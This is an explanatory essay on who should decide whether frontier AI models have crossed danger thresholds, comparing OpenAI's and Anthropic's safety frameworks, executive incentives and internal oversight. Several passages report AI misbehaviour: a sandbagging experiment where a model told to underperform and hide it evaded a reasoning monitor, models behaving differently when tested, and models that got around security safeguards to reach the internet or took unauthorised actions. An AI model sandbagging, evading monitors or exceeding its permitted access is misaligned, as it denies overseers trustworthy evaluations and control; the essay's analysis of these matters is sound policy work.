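# Who Should Decide Whether a Frontier AI Model Has Crossed a Danger Threshold

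## What is being decided, and how to compare those who might decide it

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build these models, and customers use the same model to write software, read contracts or plan laboratory work. Some of these abilities are equally useful for causing harm. A model that finds flaws in a program for engineers to repair can find the same flaws for an attacker, and a model that helps a student work out why an experiment failed could also help someone trying to grow a pathogen.

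Since 2023 companies have dealt with this danger mainly through safety frameworks, which are policies they write and publish themselves. A safety framework sets out which abilities the company treats as dangerous, how it tests for them, what protections it will add and who signs off. METR, the research organisation that proposed the idea, counted twelve such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and nine of them contained capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability, such as substantial help with a biological weapon, at which stronger safeguards become necessary. Safeguards are measures that lower the risk from a capable model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filtering and monitoring its use, limiting who may use it, and guarding its weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy.

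The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry association, compares different kinds of threshold. A limit on the computing power used in training is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, since developers keep finding ways to get more ability from less computation. A limit on risk itself, stated as the probability of a given number of deaths, would be the most direct. Aviation regulators use such limits, but AI lacks the historical data and well-understood failure modes needed to estimate risk this way. Most companies have settled on capability thresholds as a compromise. One question the Forum left open was "how to make determinations about when thresholds are crossed".

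A threshold determination requires judging whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and whether its safeguards suffice. Those who might make these two judgments range from the company's chief executive to a government regulator.

### One determination, step by step

In August and September 2026, OpenAI determined in public whether a model called GPT-6 Astra had crossed a danger threshold. It had set the threshold long before, in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers three areas (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research) with two levels in each, High and Critical. The levels refer to "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical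 systems" without human help, or if it can invent and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI then runs automated tests on every model the framework covers. Each test has a score, chosen in advance, that indicates the model may have crossed a danger threshold. Where necessary, OpenAI follows up with "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or assessments by outside evaluators. Staff report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, which may conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for more evidence.

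OpenAI reached its decision on Astra in two stages. On 7 August, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It was pausing any internal work with the model that did not yet meet tighter security rules, though testing continued. On 1 September, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so.

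The September notice also gave OpenAI's judgment on safeguards. Under the framework, that judgment rests on a separate report covering the ways harm could occur, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work and the remaining risk. Part of the evidence for Astra was that it refused 91.5% of a set of hacking requests designed to get around its training, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk but gives no figure for what is sufficient. The advisory group also considers marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists, by looking at what rivals have released.

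Someone must then authorise the release or stop it. At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone they designate makes that decision. The company released Astra on 3 September. The last step is review, in which a committee of the board can examine the decision and call for information, and the board can reverse it.

### Who holds which right

Each step can belong to a different body. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) divides the steps differently from OpenAI's framework and involves two offices that OpenAI's lacks. The Responsible Scaling Officer is an employee in charge of carrying out the policy. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a mission trust, a body that has no financial stake in a company but holds governance powers over it to protect its stated public purpose. Anthropic sets out its determinations in risk reports, which are written assessments of the danger its models pose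 and whether its safeguards are adequate.

| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Set the threshold | Advisory group recommends changes; chief executive or delegate decides | Chief executive and officer propose; board approves in consultation with the Trust |
| Test the model | Staff, with outside evaluators where OpenAI thinks it warranted | Staff, with outside parties "as appropriate" |
| Judge the crossing and the safeguards | Advisory group assesses and recommends | Staff experts draft; chief executive and officer determine |
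| Authorise or stop | Chief executive or delegate | Chief executive and officer; board and Trust as well if marginal risk plays a major role |
| Review or reverse | Board committee reviews; board may reverse | Board and Trust receive the decision; outside reviewers comment in some cases |

A decision right is recognised authority to propose, approve, veto, review or reverse a decision, and a body can hold one of these rights without the others. OpenAI's advisory group can propose a decision but cannot block one, because the company's leaders may decide without it. Anthropic's board and Trust ordinarily learn of a decision after the chief executive and the officer have made it. When the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, however, the risk report needs their explicit approval, which amounts to a veto. An outside reviewer may publish its disagreement with an Anthropic risk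 report, but Anthropic may still proceed.

In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, Fama and Jensen (1983) asked how large corporations survive when the managers who make the decisions do not bear most of the resulting gains and losses. They divided decision-making into two functions. Decision management consists of initiation (generating a proposal) and implementation, while decision control consists of ratification (choosing which proposals go ahead) and monitoring (measuring and rewarding the decision-makers' performance). They hypothesised that such organisations survive by separating the two functions, so that no individual has exclusive rights to both manage and control the same decision. In an AI company, the teams that propose a release and assemble the evidence are initiating, and whoever authorises it is ratifying.

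Separating the management of decisions from their control is harder when knowledge is difficult to pass on. Where a few people hold all the relevant knowledge, Fama and Jensen expect them to both manage and control decisions, and to own the business so that they bear the losses from their own mistakes. Ownership fails as a remedy for frontier AI because, although the people who best understand a model's test results work for the company that wants to sell it, owning shares cannot make them bear the loss of thousands of lives. The theory also covers only private organisations that people enter by contract, and in it decision control protects investors. A board could therefore monitor managers faithfully for shareholders and still leave the public at risk.

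### Why the tests seldom settle the matter

It matters who interprets a frontier model's test scores because the scores do not measure danger directly. OpenAI treats any test of such a model as a lower bound on its ability, since later users may find better ways to elicit it. Testers can also miss abilities that existing techniques would reveal. Anthropic's update log (2026) includes an October 2024 admission that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.

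Safety training also makes the scores harder to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied the release, includes a 60-question test of practical knowledge relevant to making biological weapons. The warning line was 80%, the consensus score of human experts. Astra scored 63%, but it had declined to answer many of the questions fully, and counting all of those as correct raises its score above the line, to 90%. With that adjustment, Astra exceeded the warning line on three of four tests of help to novices, including this one, and OpenAI classed it as High in biology as a precaution. OpenAI said it was "difficult" to decide where to set the lines for three newer tests, aimed at the Critical level, and chose provisional ones after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

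Scores can also overstate a model's ability. Astra got 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. In one task it failed with the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and broke in with that. OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen much of the material in training, so it built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. On this test, which is much better evidence of Astra's ability than the perfect score, it still far outperformed its predecessor, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

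A model may also recognise a test and change its behaviour. This particularly weakens evidence about safeguards, since good behaviour under observation may not carry over to ordinary use, and OpenAI lists it among the limits of Astra's alignment results. OpenAI also tested sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. When it instructed Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When it also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor reading the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers, whereas it had caught nearly all of them with GPT-5.6 Sol. The experiment is not evidence that Astra sandbags without being told to, but it makes a low score from such a model less reassuring than it used to be.

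Even with perfect measurements, whoever applies a threshold has to interpret its wording, and so partly decides what the threshold is. In April 2026, Anthropic had to clarify its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress, because readers could take it to mean either twice the progress or twice the productivity of researchers. In the policy's own example, if a normal year multiplies effective computing power by 9, a year at double pace multiplies it by 81, and doubling researchers' output need not achieve that. OpenAI's reference to "many" critical systems is also vague. The expert-led attacks it described in September concerned one hardened browser and one hardened operating system, and the company interpreted "many" cautiously. OpenAI's framework also required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards to match. In August, with Astra's status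 still uncertain, OpenAI halted some of the work and continued the rest under stricter controls. By February 2026, Anthropic was conceding that ruling out a threshold for its model Claude Opus 4.6 took more subjective assessment than it liked.

### Two ways to be wrong

A decision-maker can mistakenly clear a model that is dangerous even with its safeguards, because they underestimated the model's danger or overestimated the safeguards. They can also mistakenly hold back a model that was safe to release, or impose restrictions it did not need.

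Most of the harm from a mistaken clearance falls on people outside the company. The company also faces lawsuits and loses customers, but it cannot lose more than it has. A mistaken hold harms the company first. OpenAI's precautions in the summer of 2026 give an idea of the scale, whether or not they were necessary. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training, a delay to the largest planned training run, and monitoring that used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

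Holding back a model also hurts its users. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security work, and at first opened the model's advanced cyber abilities only to a small group of testers. Defenders who have to wait for access leave flaws unrepaired, so a mistaken hold can reduce safety as well as cost money. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The argument is serious, but it is also convenient for any company that would rather not pause, and it applies only where rivals are close behind.

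A company and the public can agree on every fact about a model and still have different interests in whether to release it, because they bear different shares of the losses from a mistake. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous with its safeguards in place, *L* the loss from a mistaken clearance and *D* the loss from a mistaken hold. The expected loss is *pL* from releasing the model and (1 − *p*)*D* from holding it, so holding is better once *p* exceeds *D*/(*L* + *D*). Suppose, purely for illustration, that *L* is 99 times *D*. Holding is then better above 1%. A company that bears all of *D* but only a tenth of *L* would, on its own interests alone, hold the model only above about 9%. If *p* is between those two figures, releasing the model serves the company's interests but not the public's.

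Mistakenly clearing a dangerous model is also easier to detect than mistakenly withholding a harmless one, because a disaster exposes the first error, but nobody learns that a model was harmless if it is never released.

### Four criteria for a decision-maker

Information access is what a decision-maker can see, such as versions of the model without refusal training, complete test records, the model's written reasoning, and the design of the safeguards. Company staff can see all of this, but an outsider sees only what the company shares or a law compels it to disclose.

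Incentives are what the decision-maker gains or loses by each answer. Those with the best access to information often have the worst incentives, since the people closest to a model usually have the most at stake in its release. Anthropic's rules for choosing outside reviewers are meant to reduce this conflict. A reviewing organisation must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and should not depend entirely on continued work from companies like it.

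Legitimacy is a body's right to decide on behalf of the people who will bear the risk. Expertise is enough to give a body that right on a question of fact, such as whether Astra can break out of a hardened browser. It is not enough for deciding how much risk of severe harm is acceptable, which is a question of value. OpenAI set its bar at thousands of casualties, for example, and a different body might have chosen hundreds. The Frontier Model Forum itself wrote that setting limits on risk involves "difficult discussions around normative tradeoffs" and should involve parties beyond the developers.

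Capacity is whether the decision-maker can do the work, which takes expertise, staff, equipment and speed. It is scarce outside the companies. Anthropic observes that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for the kind of external review it wants. Speed may be the hardest requirement to meet. Astra went from first public warning to release in 27 days, and Anthropic asks its outside reviewers to comment within 30 days. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, examined Astra before release but could not complete its tests of whether the model might evade monitoring while carrying out tasks on its own. A slow decision-maker causes mistaken holds if the model must wait for its answer, and mistaken clearances if release goes ahead without one.

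## Company executives as the final decision-makers

Senior executives of the company that built a frontier model usually make the final decision to release it, as they do at OpenAI and Anthropic. Under Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), the executive officers in charge of the company's AI governance programme, or their delegates, receive the test results with a recommendation and decide whether to accept it.

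Three other companies are less specific about who decides. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) allows the general release of a model that has reached a capability threshold only after a corporate governance function finds its safety case adequate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) leaves the decision to senior decision-makers without naming their posts. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) provides for "risk owners", each responsible for reducing a particular danger, but does not specify who approves a release.

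| Company | Framework | Final signature |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2025 | Chief executive or delegate |
| Anthropic | 2026 | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; board and Trust as well if marginal risk plays a major role |
| Microsoft | 2025 | Executive officers for AI governance, or delegates |
| Google DeepMind | 2025 | A corporate governance function, not further identified |
| Meta | 2025 | Senior decision-makers, posts not named |
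| xAI | 2025 | No final signatory named |

Apart from the limited role of Anthropic's Trust, nobody without a stake in these companies has to agree to the executives' decision. Where a company's rule is vague about who decides, outsiders also cannot tell who made a decision, which makes it harder to hold that person accountable if the decision goes wrong.

### When a competitor has weaker safeguards

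Some frameworks allow a company to relax its safeguards if a competitor has released an equally dangerous model with weaker ones. The reasoning is that if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, one company's restraint prevents little harm.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its safeguards in response to a rival only after confirming that the rival has released a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge it publicly, and stay more protective than the rival. The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it may only slow one, because a company that drops its safeguards to just above those of a careless rival gives the next company a lower standard to compare itself with.

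*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, explains how Anthropic's clause has grown broader over time. In 2023 the company could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor on course to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help to stop. The second version let it do so if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it would then put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

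Before version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic planned for strong future safeguards, which it could lower if rivals did not keep up. It now starts from a lower level and will go further if other companies do, or if it has a clear lead. It also promises to make a significant effort to match any rival whose safeguards work better, if the cost is similar.

All these clauses depend on facts about competitors that are hard to establish from outside, such as how well a rival's filters work. The executives who assess those facts would also benefit from relaxing the safeguards.

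### What executives know and what they stand to lose

The main argument for leaving the decision with executives is that they can find out more than anyone else and act immediately on what they learn. They can question the staff who ran a test, order another one and try the unrestricted model themselves. A regulator can forbid a release, but only the company's management can move engineers onto safeguards or take computing power away from training. Management can also stop work because of a suspicion, without first proving that a model has crossed a threshold.

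Executives also have some reason to be careful, because a chief executive who releases a dangerous model may lose their job, the company's customers and a large personal fortune.

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), adds in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that restraint by a leading company can spread. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in that practice. But Amodei acknowledges that this strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

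The argument against letting executives decide is that a company under commercial pressure will tend to find its own models safe. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, describes some protection from that pressure. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, while the Trust can elect a majority of the board. This makes it hard for outside investors to vote in managers who would release models faster, but just as hard for outsiders to remove founders who released models recklessly.

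The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, identifies "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, as the core of Anthropic's business plan. He interprets the company's S-1 filing to mean that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. In the same filing, Anthropic warns investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

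Anthropic's finances would make a long pause hard to bear. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion and its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion. At that rate, the commitments equal about twelve years of revenue, so Anthropic needs to keep growing quickly. Revenue also seems to respond quickly to the quality of the latest models. Mowshowitz considers the third quarter's 45% revenue growth disappointing by Anthropic's standards and attributes it partly to users disliking several Claude models while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. That is one commentator's explanation of a single quarter, but an executive deciding whether to hold back a model would have good reason to worry about losing revenue.

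### The finding on Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model crosses if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February the company announced that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold.

The automated tests were little help because the model had reached the top of the scale on most of them. According to the *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026), the finding rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. None of them believed that better supporting tools would let the model replace such a researcher within three months. The employees were sensible people to ask because they know the job well, but the survey was small and they were judging their own employer's model. Anthropic admitted that this determination was more subjective than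 it would like.

The announcement did not name who made the decision. The policy in force at the time assigned it to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to make an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks of the model pursuing its own goals and explaining how it had reduced them. Anthropic still published a report on Opus 4.6's sabotage risk alongside its finding that the model had not crossed the threshold. When it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, it had promised such a report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. Executives resolved an uncertain case in the company's favour, but did some of the work that the opposite decision would have required.

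Two weeks later, Anthropic's Version 3.0 replaced the threshold and a higher one with a single test of whether a model could double the pace of AI progress. It also dropped the promise to make an affirmative case.

### From a stop rule to a judgment

Under the earlier versions of Anthropic's policy, each capability level had a matching set of safeguards, and Anthropic would pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach a level before its safeguards were ready. The company described this as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its measures kept the risk "below acceptable levels". The competitor clause always allowed Anthropic to depart from this commitment, but many readers took it as binding, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

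Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy removed the implied promise to pause. Anthropic still commits to some safeguards whatever its rivals do, such as keeping at least its existing filters, access controls and security for chemical and biological weapons risks. The more demanding measures are now recommendations for the whole industry. They include security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model's weights, and a "strong argument" that a very capable model will not make catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months that includes its reasons for going ahead. It could therefore report that the risk across the industry was unacceptably high and still proceed.

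Anthropic gave two main reasons. The first is the collective action problem of pausing while rivals continue. Anthropic thinks it would also lose its ability to do safety research and influence the field if it paused alone. The second concerns honesty. The old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause.

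In the second reason, Anthropic concedes the central objection to letting executives make the determination. It responded by making the consequences of a crossing less severe, so that executives have less reason to deny one. Executives may be more honest as a result, but their determination also matters less. Anthropic could instead have kept the consequences and let someone who would not bear them make the determination.

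Williams and Freund first reacted badly to the change but came to support it on balance because of what they thought Anthropic would have done under the old rule. The company could have paused and fallen behind, or it could have used the competitor clause to carry on, which would have tempted it to argue that its model added little risk even when it added a lot. They thought a pause unlikely, and they prefer an honest account of the company's limits to a promise it would not keep.

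They still object that the old commitment made it embarrassing to release a model without adequate safeguards, and that a paragraph in a risk report will not attract the same scrutiny. They add that other companies may copy the weaker promise without the new reports. Anthropic could also easily have limited its own discretion, for example by requiring board approval to deploy any model above a certain capability. And if collective action is the real problem, they argue, the company should be pushing harder for regulation.

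Their remaining worry is that Anthropic sets its own goals and marks its own work. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives an example. In February 2026 the company set a goal of finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined. It compared its automated system with the outsiders' results and declared the goal complete in October, almost three months early. The goal was specific enough that Anthropic could have missed it, which counts in the company's favour, but Anthropic also chose the comparison and judged the result.

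Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, listed version 3.0 among Anthropic's actions that seemed at odds with its stated mission. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an exchange in which Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. In April 2026 Anthropic had already added a clarification that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks fit. This confirms that its executives can stop development but does not oblige them to do so.

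### The staged release of Mythos

Anthropic used this discretion within weeks. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview and judged the model too good at finding software flaws to be safe for general release, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's written policy had removed its references to cyber operations, so under a strict reading, no capability threshold prevented the company from releasing the model.

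On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. The company described Fable's capabilities as similar to those of Mythos Preview, so reduced ability cannot explain its new willingness to release. Fable came with strict safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, and Anthropic also made a version without them, Mythos 5. A US government order restricted the release days later. Executives first withheld a dangerous ability and then offered most of the model's value with safeguards on the dangerous part, an outcome that a simple stop-or-go rule would not have produced.

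Anthropic announced the April decision as a company and did not name the people who made it. It has not published a figure for the cost, but Amodei listed the delay to Mythos among safety choices that had been "very costly to us commercially". Mowshowitz accepts that the choices on the list had a substantial cost, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. If so, the list overstates how much executives give up voluntarily.

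### OpenAI's slowdown in the summer of 2026

OpenAI's executives restricted internal work with GPT-6 Astra in August, when a Critical rating in cybersecurity was still only a possibility. Defenders of executive decision-making say executives can act quickly, and this is the best example. An outside body that could act only after a model was shown to have crossed the threshold would have had to wait until September.

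Pressure also came from an incident at OpenAI, which delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. The model's behaviour on the company's own systems had shown what it could and would do, so the delay did not require a test score to pass a warning line.

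Under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive or a delegate decides whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. Slowing down means losing training time and computing power, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged that it also makes them lose ground to competitors.

The end of the episode is less reassuring because outsiders had only the two days between the September notice and the release to read the evidence and object, and they had no power to force a delay. The executives may well have been right that Astra's safeguards were adequate.

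### Anthropic's pause in November

Anthropic had its own incident that summer. Mills and Sabin (2026) report in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that the company paused some training after Claude took unauthorised actions, and that it had earlier said it would not need to pause if its guardrails were followed. Amodei presented the larger slowdown of 30 November as a precaution, not as a response to any particular incident.

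Press reports tended to conflate three separate measures. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect and block dangerous requests. It had limited internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened monitoring. It had also postponed its next generation's pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January at the earliest.

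Amodei said Anthropic paused the release because the classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", as quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). Anthropic was judging its safeguards against a standard it had set for itself. The training delay, by contrast, was meant to make the model's weights harder to steal and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it follows its users' intentions and human values. Amodei announced both delays on the company's behalf. The accounts by Johnson, Lotz and others do not mention a vote by the board or the Trust.

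The delay to training will last at least six weeks, and Anthropic may extend it. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees, including several senior leaders, from building models to safety and security work, after moving dozens earlier. These are substantial sacrifices, but Anthropic has limited them. It is continuing smaller research projects, which Amodei expects to recover some of the lost time, though far from all of it. Rojas (2026) noted in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic's existing models also remain on sale, including two that it released on 9 November.

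The company's shares, which had begun trading that month, rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. The rise is weak evidence that investors reward caution, because buyers may have been responding to rumours over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

The announcement counts against the prediction that commercial pressure always wins. In October, Mowshowitz had concluded from the share filing that, apart from admitting outside evaluators, Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did. A month later it was slowing down alone. Critics object mainly that six weeks is too short. In the AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) calls the essay a step in the right direction but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, probably with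 international agreement.

Amodei's proposals also suggest that competition limits what a company will do alone. The essay recommends a law requiring companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait, which is a reasonable start but less than a quarter of the delay its chief executive wants for every company. Amodei also suggested that Congress could empower a federal centre to decide when a pause in training is warranted, which would take part of the decision away from executives like him.

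## Internal safety officers and advisory groups

The executives who approve a release depend on their employees to test the model and interpret the results. OpenAI also gives a committee of employees, the Safety Advisory Group, a formal role in checking the decision. Anthropic gives that role to one employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer.

| | Safety Advisory Group (OpenAI) | Responsible Scaling Officer (Anthropic) |
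|---|---|---|
| Appointed by | Company leadership, for one-year terms | Not specified in the policy |
| Reports to | Company leadership | Not specified; the board and Trust receive the decisions |
| Part in a release decision | Recommends | Decides jointly with the chief executive |
| Can block a release alone | No | Apparently, by withholding approval, but no rule covers a disagreement |

### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

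The group's work starts well before a release. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, it approves the threat models, which describe how a dangerous ability could lead to severe harm. It also makes the final decision when staff are unsure whether the framework covers a model. This is the only decision in the process that the group makes alone, and it matters because a model outside the framework does not have to go through the framework's tests.

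Once staff have reported on a model's abilities and safeguards, OpenAI's advisory group can recommend release, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them inadequate. If it finds them inadequate, it can propose stronger safeguards or a more limited release. It may also ask outside experts to review the evidence. OpenAI wants the group's further demands to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk, so the group has to consider the effects of delay as well as the danger. The chief executive or a delegate then accepts or rejects the recommendation.

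OpenAI's leadership chooses the members and chair of its Safety Advisory Group and decides each year whether to reappoint them. The chair makes the final decision when one is needed, so even a majority of members may not control what the group recommends.

The group may have more influence than its formal powers suggest. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, published in April 2025, identified the chair as Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at OpenAI for five years. A company spokesperson credited Agarwal with "all of the evaluation calls" about which protections were necessary. OpenAI did not name the other members in its framework.

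If an executive overruled the group, there would also be a record of it. OpenAI records the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of its recommendation, with some limits for very sensitive information. OpenAI promises to publish its own reasons for releasing a model, but it does not promise to publish the group's advice.

The group still has only an advisory role under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. That could change, since OpenAI was preparing another version of its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

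### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic gives its officer much more to do. The officer approves decisions to develop or deploy models, reviews major contracts for consistency with the Responsible Scaling Policy, and checks that there are enough resources to carry out the policy. The officer also decides what the policy means when its wording is unclear, and receives reports that the company has broken it.

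The officer sees each risk report near the end of its preparation, after other employees, and usually trusted outsiders, have checked it for weak methods and missing evidence. The chief executive and the officer must send the internal criticisms to the board and the Trust along with their decision, which makes it harder to hide an objection from the people who oversee them.

Since the policy requires approval from both the chief executive and the officer, the officer should be able to stop a release by refusing. But Anthropic has no published rule for what happens if the two disagree, and does not specify who can appoint or remove the officer. If the chief executive can replace an officer who refuses, the veto is much weaker.

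Much therefore depends on who holds the post. Sam McCandlish, an early holder, co-founded Anthropic. A co-founder is harder to push aside than an ordinary employee, but stands to gain far more money if the company succeeds.

The officer's duties can also conflict, because someone who helped decide that a model was safe to release may later receive a complaint that the decision broke the policy. Anthropic partly addresses this by letting staff send complaints to other people.

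### An internal audit function

Many large companies have an internal audit department, which checks whether other departments' controls work. It does not run those controls, and it reports to the board instead of the managers it examines. Jonas Schuett, who studies AI governance, argued in 2023 that frontier AI developers should have one too.

An internal auditor could check whether staff ran the tests they had promised, set the warning thresholds before seeing the scores, and passed on the unfavourable results. The auditor would not need to judge whether a model can help make a biological weapon. The board would then have a source of information other than the executives whose decisions it is supposed to review.

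A company could staff an internal audit function with its own employees, an outside firm or both. Employees would know the systems better, but an outside firm would have less to lose from annoying one client. The auditors could check only whether the company followed its procedures, or also whether its reasoning about risk is sound. Checking the reasoning would be more useful, but it requires people with the same rare skills as the teams they are checking. The company would also have to decide whether a release must wait for the auditors to finish. Schuett proposed the function mainly as a way to inform the board, and warned that senior managers could capture it.

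Anthropic promises regular internal reviews of how it carries out its policy, but does not require the reviewers to be independent of the teams involved or to report to the board. It also commissions an outside review about once a year, which covers whether it followed procedures but not whether its decisions were right.

A review that Anthropic published in October 2024 shows both the value of such checks and the case for making them independent. The company found that it had completed one round of tests three days late and had replaced some of the tasks named in its policy without amending the policy. One set of tests was also not designed to establish the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged that all the lapses it found posed minimal risk. It responded to the missed deadline by extending the interval between tests from three months to six, because rushed testing had lowered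 quality. That change may have been sensible, but Anthropic was relaxing a deadline it had itself missed, and an independent auditor could have told the board whether it agreed with the decision.

### What insiders know and what they can lose

Internal safety staff have close access to models and test records that outsiders lack. They are also there throughout development, so unlike an outsider who arrives a few weeks before release, they can object before a training run starts, when plans are easier to change.

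The incentives of internal safety officers and advisers are much worse. The company they are checking sets their pay, decides whether to promote them, and can dismiss them. At OpenAI, a member of the advisory group who keeps recommending delay may not be reappointed. Staff who own shares also lose money if a delay lets a rival get ahead. Chief risk officers at banks are in a similar position.

Executives also control the resources that safety staff need. *Obsolete* cites a report in *Fortune* that OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people, never received the computing power the company had promised it. Under the Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or a delegate is responsible for providing resources for the safety work. A safety team with complete access to a model can still miss what the model can do if the team lacks computing power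 or time.

The advisory group's legitimacy is also weak. Deciding whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk is partly a value judgment, and nobody outside OpenAI chose the group's members to make it.

### How an objection reaches someone with authority

An employee who thinks the executives are wrong needs a way to tell someone who can overrule them. At OpenAI, any employee can report a suspected breach of the Preparedness Framework, and the company promises to investigate. The company also had an anonymous "integrity hotline" by 2024, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

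Anthropic has published more detail about where reports go. Staff can report a breach anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to other recipients, at least one of whom is an executive who does not work under the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one possible recipient must be a board member. Every quarter, the board receives a summary of reports, including those the company found unsubstantiated. Including unsubstantiated reports is valuable because management could otherwise keep a complaint from the board by rejecting it.

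Employees also need to know enough to object. Until July 2026, Anthropic had to share its complete risk reports with all staff who had regular security clearance. It now has to share them with at least 200 employees, and gives the others a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic attributed the change to the sensitivity of some material and the company's growth. A weak argument is still hard to hide from 200 readers, but a company that picks the readers could leave out the employees most likely to object.

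A route to the board is of little use if people are punished for using it. After a major security incident, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, sent the board a memo about protecting the company's secrets from espionage. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* relays Aschenbrenner's account that the human resources department gave him an official warning for doing so. This is only his side of the story, but a reporting policy should prevent what he describes.

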